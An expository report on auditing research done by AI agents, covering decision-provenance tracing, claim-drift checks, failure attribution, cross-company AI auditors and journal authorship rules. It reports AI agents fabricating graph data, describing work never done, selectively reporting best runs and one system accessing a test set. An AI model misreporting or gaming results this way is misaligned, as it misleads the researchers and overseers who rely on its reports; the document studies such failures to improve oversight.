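Confidentiality is harder, because the most informative records are often the most sensitive. They may include patient data, unpublished ideas or, in security research, instructions for attacking a system. Binkyte and colleagues suggest different levels of access. A reviewer might get the settings and hashes, while a trusted auditor might get the logs with sensitive parts removed. A reviewer who has only a hash can't judge what the model contributed, but can later check that the auditor saw the original file.

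Yin and colleagues add a useful rule that removing the content of an entry should not remove the fact that it existed. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. In a hash chain, the codes still match after somebody deletes the text and keeps its hash. But if the deleted text was short, such as "participant 12: positive", an outsider could hash both possible results and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

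Penkov and Shen had to make such a compromise with their own data. They published the log with users' names replaced, and the records of the traced projects without titles or descriptions. They kept the full database private because it contains personal account data and unpublished results. This protects their colleagues but presumably also removes the free text in which the agents named their source files, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the audit.

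## Reconstructing who decided what and where an error entered

A complete trace can contain thousands of messages. To work out which ones mattered, an auditor reconstructs *decision provenance*: who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each step, and on what evidence. AI auditors can now do most of the reading. Their totals for a whole project seem fairly reliable, but they make too many mistakes about individual decisions for their findings alone to justify blaming a person.

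### Turning messages into decisions

The most detailed audit so far is in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). One scientist and a team of AI agents mapped films of nanoparticles with X-rays at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The team exchanged 4,794 messages over three sessions, which included more than 50 hours of activity.

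A Claude model then audited the messages in five steps:

1. Two raters label each message as mainly an idea, decision, finding, correction, question, status report or something else, without seeing who sent it. Both raters are the same model with differently worded instructions.
2. Two separate passes list every idea, decision, finding and correction in the relevant messages, because one message can contain several. Each item on the list is an *event*. If only one pass finds an event, two of three verifiers must confirm it.
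3. The auditor links the events. A decision can take up an idea or rely on a finding. A correction points to the wrong claim, to the message where somebody caught the problem and to the message that reports the fix.
4. The auditor searches forward from each idea for its outcome, such as adopted, deferred or declined, and for any later reversal.
5. It connects decisions to the file edits that carried them out, and findings to the edits that produced them.

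Joining these links gives a chain from idea to decision to code to result. In one chain, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to compare measurement 460 with neighbouring measurements. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, so the agent looked at the plot, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team then used the peak to decide where to measure next.

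Listing events separately from the messages that contain them greatly changes how credit is divided. In the third session, the scientist wrote 58% of the messages that were mainly ideas but proposed only 21% of the ideas. The lead agent wrote only 42 such messages, but all its messages together contained 283 ideas.

### Who decided what at the beamline

The table gives the range across the three sessions:

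| Share of | Scientist | Lead agent | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | under 1% | 74–86% | 14–25% |
| Messages | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Decisions on somebody else's idea | 51–55% | 35–44% | 5–10% |
| Errors introduced | 5–6% | 45–61% | 28–40% |
| Errors caught | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

The scientist made about a third of all decisions, and just over half of the decisions about other participants' ideas, despite contributing almost none of the words. The scientist's own ideas also led to changes in the code more often, at 48–61%, compared with 36–45% of the lead agent's ideas and 25–30% of the specialists'.

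These figures don't mean that the scientist came up with most of their own decisions, since between 41% and 56% of those decisions adopted an idea from the lead agent. The audit also counts an approval the same whether the scientist considered it for an hour or typed "yes" without reading it. How carefully the scientist considered a decision matters a great deal if it turns out to be wrong, but the messages often won't show this.

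The audit can also miss decisions that nobody discussed, because it takes its events from messages and uses the edits to see what became of them. In the invented paper on refusals, nobody discussed the line that skips empty replies, so it would be an edit with no matching decision. An auditor could search for such edits, and they might be the most useful thing to look for in a study where agents write all the code.

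The reasons for decisions are even harder to recover. Luthra and colleagues cite a study of microscope records that could not fully reconstruct why people had made their choices. Trattner (2026) therefore argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that researchers should keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. A scientist could write one line at the time about why an idea was worth adopting, which an auditor would otherwise have to guess.

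### One error from setting to fix

In the third session, the team set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. However, the program that chose the positions kept placing them on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist saw this in the reporting agent's plot, and the agent that chose the positions then corrected the code.

It isn't obvious who is to blame. The fault was in the code, but the lead agent had confirmed a setting without checking that it had any effect. The checking agent in the invented case made a similar mistake. The scientist found the problem without reading any code, by noticing that the points on a plot were in the wrong places.

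The three sessions contained 392 corrections. Depending on the session, two or more participants were involved in introducing, catching or fixing the error in 59–68% of cases, while one participant did all three in only 7–13%. Asking who could have stopped an error, and when, is therefore often more useful than asking who made it.

The agents and the scientist also tended to catch different problems. The agents found many by reading code and logs. For example, they corrected the scientist about a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist more often noticed results that made no physical sense, such as measurements drifting towards the wrong crystal structure or the software fitting an orientation where there was no valid peak.

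For 36 of the 392 corrections, the auditor found no message that introduced the error. More importantly, the audit covers only errors that somebody caught during the work. Nobody caught the empty replies until after publication, so the auditor would have had no correction to trace.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

There is no ground truth for who had an idea, so Luthra and colleagues compared the auditor with people and with other models. On 60 sampled messages, the auditor's labels agreed with those of two human annotators with kappas of 0.44 and 0.48, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.47). Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as idea and decision, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

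Two OpenAI models agreed with the auditor more closely than the people did, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.71. The auditor's two raters agreed with each other at 0.90 or more across all messages. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the sample of 60 deliberately included 17 messages on which the auditor's raters had disagreed. But they are a reason not to treat agreement between two copies of one model as evidence that both are right.

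Whole chains are a stricter test because a chain counts as correct only if every link is right, including who gets the credit. One human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains (86%) but only 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains (62%). The OpenAI models checked all 392 correction chains and 450 decision chains, and confirmed 79% to 87% of them. Each model agreed with the human on only 7 of the 13 decision chains that the human checked.

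Small errors add up along a chain. If an auditor gets each of four links right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole chain will be right

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

of the time. At 90% per link, the figure falls to 0.66. An auditor can therefore look very accurate on single labels and still be wrong about a third of the stories it assembles from them.

The totals are more reliable. When Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models confirmed, the share of decisions that drew on another participant's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%, and the share of corrections with several participants hardly changed. Detector results are likewise more reliable for a whole literature than for one author. An institution that wants to hold someone responsible for one decision should have a person read the messages in that chain, which might take a few minutes.

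These results all come from one scientist at one beamline, working with one company's agents. A scientist who knew less about X-rays might have approved more and caught fewer errors. Luthra and colleagues don't claim that the shares would be the same for other teams, and no second audit of this kind exists yet.

### Auditing the paper or auditing the trace

To find errors that nobody noticed at the time, an auditor has to check the claims against the work. A reader who has only the paper can't easily do this.

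The test that Mo cites is from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They checked two AI research systems for flaws such as leaked test data and selective reporting, using a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes that they invented so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

Neither system leaked test data, but both sometimes made up their own dataset or used only part of the one they had, without saying so in the paper. Both also used test results to choose which experiments to report. Undark (2026) describes one system that reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100% on data in which the researchers had flipped a fifth of the labels at random. Even a perfect method should score only about 80% on such data.

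Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each study was flawed. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.48, about what tossing a coin would achieve if half the studies were flawed. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74% and its F1 score to 0.75.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also concludes that reading the manuscript isn't enough and that access to the full workflow greatly improves reliability. Newer models may well do better than 74%. They have less room to improve on the paper-only figure, because even an excellent reader can't detect seven omitted runs out of eight from the paper alone.

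*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score in a more recent test. Its research system saves every query, result and version of the code, and an audit agent can search these records and rerun analyses. When the researchers inserted errors into the system's claims, the audit agent identified them with an F1 score of 0.965. In a separate study, people who could use the audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code.

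The human study gave one group both the full record and an AI to search it, so it can't show how much each one helped. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Changing a number in a claim makes it conflict with the rest of the record, but a misunderstanding can affect the plan, the code and the results in the same way and leave no mismatch.

The audit agent has found at least one real problem, though. The research system had access to the test set while developing a model. Queen and colleagues located the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and reran the affected research. They could not have done this with only a conventional paper, which does not include earlier checkpoints to restore.

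AI help doesn't always improve checking. When teams assessed whether social science results could be reproduced, AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but did not outperform human-only teams (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*).

### Real numbers from the wrong run

The largest audit of agent-written papers suggests that such errors are common. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers with code and logs. A judge model then checked each paper against conditions the agents had seen in advance, such as a requirement that every number trace to a log entry.

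Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were that the paper described work nobody had done, that it didn't match its code, and that its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. A submission failed if it missed a single condition, so some of these failures may be minor. Even so, most of the agents had no submission that passed.

Most of the unsupported numbers do not seem to be fabricated. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), people traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

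Suppose the agents in the invented case had run their test twice, getting 81 when they counted empty replies as refusals and 69 when they skipped them. Both numbers would be in their files. If the paper then reported 69 as the count that includes empty replies, the claim would be false, but a program that only searched the files for "69" would accept it. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, a search like this accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

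A better checker also tests whether the words around a number in the paper fit the place where the number appears in the files. It compares the result with those for similar decoy numbers to see how easily a match could arise by accident. People judged that 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) were traceable.

But the checker certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable. A journal could therefore use it to clear the numbers it certifies, but a missing certification isn't grounds for accusing anyone. A language model with the same evidence recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

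Two people who labelled the same 48 claims agreed on where the numbers came from with a kappa of 0.89, while the annotators of the X-ray messages reached only 0.47 on what each message was for. People can apparently settle which run produced a number, but whether something was an idea or a decision is partly a matter of taste. An audit meant to support accountability should probably rely on questions of the first kind where it can.

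Agents can also make this reconstruction easier by recording the source of each number as they work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

A link to the right file doesn't reveal selective reporting. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Each number could have come from the run the paper named. The transcripts showed what the agents had done, and removing the selection eliminated most of the claimed improvement.

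### Claims that nobody can check

An auditor can confirm a claim, find that it is wrong, or find too little evidence to decide. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes. It calls an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its evidence *claim drift*. For example, an agent plans to add a component to a model, ends up replacing the model, and then reports the score as if it had added the component.

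They look for drift at three points: between the earlier literature and the idea, between the idea and the code, and between the experiment and the conclusion. Their claim-drift rate is

(D + U) / N

where D is the number of claims with a confirmed mismatch, U is the number that nobody can verify, and N is the number that needed the link in question. Across three research tasks, the rate was 3.6–16.7% for their own system, XCIENTIST, and 10–100% for three others.

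The name of the measure is misleading, because most of the claims it counts haven't been shown to drift. Adding up the counts for all tasks and all three kinds of link gives a clearer picture:

| | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7%) |
| The three other systems together | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

The main difference is that XCIENTIST leaves better records. An auditor couldn't check half of the links in the other systems' work. Some of those claims are presumably true and some false, but the audit doesn't show how many. Among the links an auditor could check, 14 of 172 (8%) were wrong for the other systems and 3 of 336 (1%) for XCIENTIST.

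This suggests that XCIENTIST also makes fewer mistakes, but the counts are small. Its developers designed the system around the three links that they later audited, which gives it an advantage. A system built around different records would look worse in this audit even if its science were just as good.

When assigning responsibility, an unverifiable claim should count against whoever published it, though less heavily than a false one. Otherwise, a careless laboratory would protect itself best by deleting its logs.

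### Finding the step that caused a failure

Once an auditor knows that a result is wrong, they need to find where the error entered. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which agent causes task failures and when?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

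Language models did badly at identifying which agent made an error and at which step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

These results come from models well over a year old, so they probably understate what an auditor can do today. Newer tools for the same job include StepFinder and AgentDebugX, both from 2026. Luthra and colleagues cite both tools but still write that automatically identifying the responsible agent and step "remains difficult".

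The decisive error is hard to identify partly because of how it is defined. In the invented case, several participants could have prevented the error. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a single answer, the line that skips empty replies, but people still have to decide what counts as a mistake. If the researcher had left the definition of a refusal out of her first instructions, someone could argue that the decisive error came before the agent wrote anything.

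The benchmark also uses tasks with known answers. In research, a result may be wrong without anyone knowing, and an AI auditor asked to find the fault in a sound study might well report one that doesn't exist.

If the code and data survive, rerunning them is much better evidence than a model's reading of the log. For example, a model could flag five suspicious lines, including the one that skips empty replies. The reader could remove that line, apply the paper's definition and rerun the program on the saved replies. The count would change from 69 to 81, confirming where the error was. Even an inaccurate model can save time if its suggestions are quick to test.

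### Auditors from the same family

In the X-ray experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 audited agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the agent that passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of 15 problems.

One worry is that language models tend to rate their own output more highly than people do, and experiments suggest that this is partly because they recognise that output as their own. But *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) cites later work showing that much of this apparent favouritism reflects real differences in quality, and that only about half of the significant cases remain in a test that hides who wrote what.

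The other worry is that models with similar training may share blind spots. Dong and Chen call this a conjecture. It is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in research audits.

The two audits give some reassurance. The OpenAI models confirmed most of the chains that Claude had reconstructed, and the main shares barely changed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown* with a model from another company. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order as GPT-6-Astra had, but passed twice as many submissions. The figure of 114 failures out of 135 therefore depends heavily on the judge. The ranking may not, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out favouritism.

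Dong and Chen's answer is to require an auditor from a different company. Their procedure works like this:

1. Whenever the research agent finishes a piece of work, ordinary scripts check it for things such as missing sources and inconsistent units.
2. A model from another company compares the work with a rulebook that a person wrote. It can block the work only by citing a rule, and it can't overrule a failed script.
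3. The research agent revises the work. If a problem survives three rounds, a person decides.

The reports and verdicts go into a version history, so outsiders can see what the auditor objected to and what it let through. The auditor sees the finished files but never the research agent's prompts or reasoning. This is meant to stop the agent's account from influencing the auditor, but it also withholds some of the evidence that helped so much in Luo and colleagues' test.

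Dong and Chen tried to measure the benefit by planting 43 defects in 20 of 30 artificial pieces of work. A Claude auditor found 38 of the defects and a GPT auditor found 41. But the GPT auditor blocked all 30 pieces, including the 10 without defects, so its verdicts didn't separate defective work from sound work. It had applied a rule about giving a source for "each numeric entry" literally, while the Claude auditor had applied it more loosely.

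A more serious problem is that the list of planted defects had been public from the start. A simple program had also produced all 30 pieces, so neither model was auditing work from its own family. Dong and Chen say the trial therefore can't show whether cross-company auditing is better. It does show that two models can interpret the same rulebook very differently, and that a vague rule can make an auditor useless.

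A cross-company audit of the project itself exposed the public list. In the laboratory version of the system, an OpenAI-based auditor checked a Claude-based chemistry agent 21 times and raised 23 distinct problems. A later check confirmed that 20 had been fixed. These examples are encouraging, but neither was compared with an audit using a model from the same company as the agent's, which might have found the same problems.

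Checking with a different company's model also doesn't guarantee independent errors, because large models learn from much of the same text. When a script can do the check, it is more independent than a model. In one of Dong and Chen's tests, a model comparing two energies that differed by 0.00009 electronvolts made an arithmetic error of up to 0.0018 electronvolts, about 20 times the difference. A four-line script got the comparison right every time.

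Cross-company auditing reduces confidentiality, since a second company receives the unpublished work. It also leaves the human operator largely unsupervised. The operator can rerun an audit until it passes or publish only the favourable reports. They can also name a different model from the one that did the audit, because the system does not yet verify which company's model replied.

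## Deciding who answers for the work

Even a complete audit doesn't settle who has to answer for a faulty line of code, because that depends on what each person had a duty to do. Suppose the logs show that two co-authors never opened the program. If one had agreed to check the code and the other had joined only to advise on statistics, only the first failed in a duty.

### Why the people answer for everything

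Most journals rely on some version of this argument:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system can't answer for anything.
3. So an AI system can't be an author.
4. Somebody must answer for every part of a published paper.
5. So the named authors answer for all of it, including what AI produced.

Premise 2 is mostly about law and institutions, which more capable models won't change by themselves. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, points out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Caparelli Piochi notes in *Credit Where Credit Is Due* that they also can't testify in a misconduct investigation or face professional sanctions.

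*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the dispute that began when some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author in the winter of 2022–23. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough. Thorp argued that researchers shouldn't use AI to prepare manuscripts at all. Most journals settled on letting researchers use AI but not list it as an author.

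Premise 1 is easier to attack. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that many human authors don't meet the responsibility requirement either. In a large medical study, the person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and often nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the requirement, and might then have to accept AI authors. They could enforce it and exclude many people who now count as authors. Or they could make each author answer only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

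*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) develops the last option. Contributors need "authorial warrant", meaning they can understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the paper. They must have evaluated the result in a suitable way, such as by testing code or checking sources, but they don't have to be able to produce it without AI.

One difficulty is that the parts people answer for may not add up to the whole paper. If one author answers for the research question and another for the text, nobody answers for a line of code that an agent added. Premise 4 then requires a guarantor, a named person who answers for the integrity of the whole study. (Levy's own article has one.)

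### The current rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its widely used recommendations in January (ICMJE, 2026). Authors may not list or cite an AI tool as an author. *Use of AI by Authors* requires them to disclose, in both the cover letter and the paper, how they used AI. People are responsible for everything they submit, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. The annotated recommendations also say that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results.

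COPE similarly holds authors "fully responsible" even for the parts that an AI tool produced, as quoted in Oklahoma State University's *publisher policies*. COPE's 2025 guidance also recommends retracting papers that misrepresent how they were made, including those with undisclosed AI involvement, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

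Publishers follow the same pattern, with some additions. Springer excludes language models as authors because authorship carries accountability, according to its policy as quoted in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* lets journals ask authors for their prompts and the model's outputs. Zhang Miao reported in *China Youth Daily* that at least five Chinese journals published AI rules within about two weeks in August 2026. One of the journals accepts only natural persons with full legal capacity as authors.

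These rules barely specify what a responsible author has to do. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, names three duties: to oversee the agents carefully, to disclose their contribution accurately, and to answer questions and concerns about the research. These duties apply during the work, at publication and afterwards, respectively, so an author can meet one and fail another. For example, a researcher who never looks at the code but promptly corrects the published paper has met the third duty but not the first.

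None of these duties depends on who wrote the text. An earlier essay, Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes an author's main task as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence. Someone can do that even if they wrote very few of the words.

### Why attribute anything, then?

If the authors answer for everything, a reader can see who is responsible from the title page. A log showing that an agent wrote 99% of the code wouldn't change that, just as a restaurant is responsible for a bad meal whichever cook made it.

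Even when it's clear who answers for a meal, the restaurant needs to know who cooked it, and a health inspector may too. Similarly, there are four reasons to keep track of contributions in research even when responsibility is already settled.

When a number in a paper turns out to be wrong, one task is to find the cause. The authors can't reliably correct the number, or avoid repeating the mistake, until they know which step produced it.

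A record of the work is also needed to judge how careful people were. A researcher who tested a program properly and still missed a fault deserves milder treatment than one who never opened it, though both must correct the paper. Without a record, nobody could tell the two apart or enforce the duty to oversee.

When one paper proves unreliable, attribution also helps to find others that may be affected. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* warns that when someone has published a fraudulent paper, editors cannot assume that person's earlier work is valid. An agent can similarly repeat an honest mistake across papers. If a laboratory finds such a mistake, and its records show that 12 of its 60 papers used the same agent with the same instructions, it can check those 12 first.

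Finally, attribution matters for credit. A hiring committee that wants somebody who can design experiments needs to know whether the candidate designed the ones in the paper.

The first three reasons support recording decisions, checks and agent versions. They are much weaker reasons for recording who worded each sentence, so the objection holds against much routine tracking of prose.

### Answering for work that nobody could check

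A more troubling objection is that the rules may blame people for failing to do the impossible. Mo gives the example of an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight. A researcher who spent one minute on each would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

One reply, convincing in some cases, is that nobody has to publish more than they can check. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference. One team admitted that language models had generated its entire submission and that nobody on the team had read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past the referees. It is fair to hold them responsible for the paper.

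The reply is weaker for a junior researcher whose supervisor sets the pace of work. The Hastings Center describes a warning that heavy reliance on agents could create a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible for a harmful error. A rule can always assign responsibility to someone, but that doesn't help if the person had no realistic chance of preventing the error.

Several writers have tried to match responsibility to what people can check. Mo suggests that standards should specify which person must verify each AI contribution. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that a team could instead appoint one "AI guarantor" for all its AI-assisted work. When nobody can explain how a model reached a result, Caparelli Piochi would hold the authors responsible for the tests they used to validate it and for the decision to publish.

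Naming a verifier makes the duty clear before anything goes wrong. But it doesn't show that anyone checked the work, and a laboratory could name its most junior member every time. So verifiers should also state what they did, such as "read all 400 lines and ran the program on three empty replies". An editor could then apply Mirończuk's test and ask the verifier to defend the claim without relying on the model's output.

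Limits on volume address the shortage of time more directly. Mo proposes that agents stop for human review after a set number of experiments or hours of computing, or when they move from exploring ideas to testing them. Programs would make routine checks, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and the most important claims would get a full review. But random samples are likely to miss a single fault. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of a 400-line program has a one in ten chance of seeing the faulty line, so reading the lines that affect the main result is better.

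Institutions and developers could also share liability. An employer that demands more output than its staff can check has contributed to the errors. The case for holding a developer liable is stronger when users can't detect a fault, for example if an agent reports a test that it never ran. Journals can't impose this liability, since ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* applies to authors, reviewers, editors and publishers. Contracts or laws would be needed. Each party might also wait for another to act, so the authors should keep the duty to explain and correct the paper even if others share the penalty.

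### Who counts as the author of nuclear software?

Safety-critical engineering has long had rules about independent checking, and *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Idaho National Laboratory, May 2026) applies them to AI agents. The laboratory develops TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion reactor. TMAP8 follows a nuclear industry standard that requires someone other than a change's originator to verify it.

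If an agent counted as the originator of a change it wrote, the person who instructed it could approve the change as an "independent" checker, even though any misunderstanding in the instructions would also affect the check. The Idaho paper therefore treats the person directing the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. A second person must verify the change, and no AI reviewer can take that person's place.

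The team tried its rules on two additions to TMAP8, each of which compares the program with a published experiment. In the first, a Claude-based agent left out a term for tritium released as radiation damage heals, a point on which the original publication was ambiguous. The code ran but overestimated the trapped tritium, and finding the cause took human review and extensive testing. In the second, an OpenAI agent made up some of the data points it was meant to read from a graph and expressed no doubt about the result. People then had to read the graph by hand.

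These examples support the rule about human verifiers, because a second agent working from the same ambiguous publication might well have left out the same term.

Each change also needed a label describing the AI's involvement, a link to a statement of the change's purpose, and a log of the session. But the agents sometimes overlooked written instructions in long sessions, so the paper recommends scripts that automatically add the log to each change.

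The AI-written summaries of these logs obscured some of the agents' decisions, so a verifier who read only the summary could approve a decision without knowing about it. The full logs take up a lot of space, and the paper suggests simplifying or compressing the older ones. That is risky if it removes details, because researchers often discover errors months later.

One addition took about 6 hours, while a similar one in the past took 4–5 days. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and according to the paper, faster writing leaves more to review. The project treats code that adds bulk without being useful as a defect, which limits the volume of code.

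The rules may be harder to apply elsewhere. Both additions could be checked against experimental results, so mistakes were easier to notice than in a study with no known answer. The people who wrote the rules also ran the trial.

### What authors disclose

Most rules depend on authors disclosing their use of AI but give them little guidance on what to write. A reader would learn almost nothing from the model statement offered by the ACM, a computing society, in which authors report using ChatGPT to generate "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc."

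Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used a language model to analyse 13,867 disclosures from two conferences. They found one in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. They also surveyed 109 computer scientists about what disclosures should cover:

| | ICLR disclosures | EMNLP disclosures | Survey |
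|---|---|---|---|
| AI edited the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% | Disclosure rarely necessary |
| AI wrote or edited code | 16.1% | 23.3% | Sometimes necessary |
| AI generated synthetic data | 2.1% | 2.5% | Usually necessary |
| Authors accept responsibility | 23% | 2% | 71% expect this |

So authors mostly disclose the uses that readers care about least. This may be partly because they use AI far more often for editing than for generating data.

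Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same disclosure, word for word. In it, the authors say that a model only polished the language, that they developed all the ideas themselves, and that they take full responsibility. The disclosure includes everything the survey respondents wanted. It may be true of some of the papers, but it is poor evidence of how the work was divided in any of them.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors list their uses of AI by importance, describe how people checked the results and include a statement of responsibility. This would be an improvement, but authors could reuse the same answers in another paper too. As Mirończuk argues, even a detailed disclosure doesn't show that anyone can defend the claims. A short record of the choices that AI shaped, like the one Trattner recommends, would at least be harder to reuse.

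Many authors don't disclose their AI use. He and Bu estimate that AI use exceeded disclosure by about 40 to 1 in early 2025. Their method can't separate language polishing from writing whole passages, so some of the missing disclosures may not have been necessary. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey that relied on respondents to admit undisclosed use. The survey found that around half of language model use went undisclosed, and more than three quarters among early-career researchers and PhD students.

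Some of this is confusion. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose. The much higher disclosure rate at ICLR, which encouraged a separate section for disclosures, suggests that asking directly helps.

But authors also have reasons to hide AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear harsher reviews and doubts about their originality. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 members of the US public expected less accurate results from a researcher who delegated work to a language model than from one who delegated it to a PhD student. Experts might react differently, but authors can't assume that they will.

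Authors who hide their use of AI take little risk. Kretschmer reports that authors who broke SODA's disclosure rule were rarely disciplined. Suppose an author would lose 1 unit of reputation by disclosing AI use and 50 by getting caught hiding it. The author would then lose less reputation on average by hiding it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 2%.

Harsher penalties would make detector errors more damaging, so it seems better to make honest disclosure less risky. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until they have judged the paper, because a disclosure may reveal that an author isn't a native speaker. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) go further in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. Their proposal would also leave readers with fewer routine statements to ignore.

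### An identity for AI systems without authorship

Excluding AI systems from authorship leaves no obvious place to record a large contribution by one. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe how, in February 2026, four physicists added an OpenAI employee as an author of a preprint "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. This satisfied the rule that authors must be people, but left unclear whether the employee answers for the work or represents the model.

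Caparelli Piochi proposes a separate section for AI contributors that would give the system's identifier, what it did, how people validated the results and any known limitations. Named people would accept responsibility for specific parts of the work. Even if an AI system made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, the people would be the authors and the AI would be treated as an instrument, like a telescope.

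A citable identifier would be most useful for finding other affected papers. A model's name alone isn't enough for this, because developers can change a model without notice and the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Mo therefore recommends reporting the version, the date of access, the instructions and the settings. Citations to a model could also become free advertising for its developer, which is another reason to treat them as references to an instrument.

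### Applying the rules to the wrong number

The researcher in the invented case is the only person involved, so under all of these rules she is the only possible author and must answer for the 31% figure. She has to explain the error and correct the figure to 19%. The agents belong in the methods section, or in an AI contributor section if the journal has one.

She also seems to have failed in her duty to oversee the agents. She could have read the program, which had about 400 lines, in an afternoon and run it on one empty reply in minutes, so she can't reasonably say that the work was impossible to check. She might have had a better excuse if the agents had run 10,000 analyses.

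The second agent's check wouldn't count as verification under the Idaho rule, and neither would her own, since she directed the work. She needed a colleague to compare the program with the definition in the paper. If a colleague had signed as verifier and missed the line, they would have to explain why, but she would still have to correct the paper.

If she hid the agents' involvement, the journal could treat that as misconduct and retract the paper. Otherwise, a correction would probably be enough, because refusals did fall.

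A disclosure such as "We used AI to write code and take full responsibility" would meet most expectations but wouldn't help anyone find the error. Reviewers would have known exactly where to look if they had read "An agent wrote the test program, a second agent reran it, and no person read it." She should now check the other programs the agent wrote for her, since any that skip empty replies could have the same fault.

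## AI-run safety research inside AI companies

Journals can hold authors to account partly because outsiders can read a paper and repeat the work, but much of the safety research inside AI companies never becomes a paper. Suppose the researcher in the invented case works for the company that makes the chatbot, and her agents are testing whether a new version gives dangerous answers. If their program counts missing replies as safe, the new version will look safer than it is. The company might release it because of that result, and nobody outside the company would have the replies or the code to find the mistake.

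The agents may also run on the model they are testing, or on a closely related one. The same error about what counts as dangerous could then affect both the chatbot's answers and the program that grades them. Having another company audit the work is harder here because that company would be a competitor.

### What the companies count

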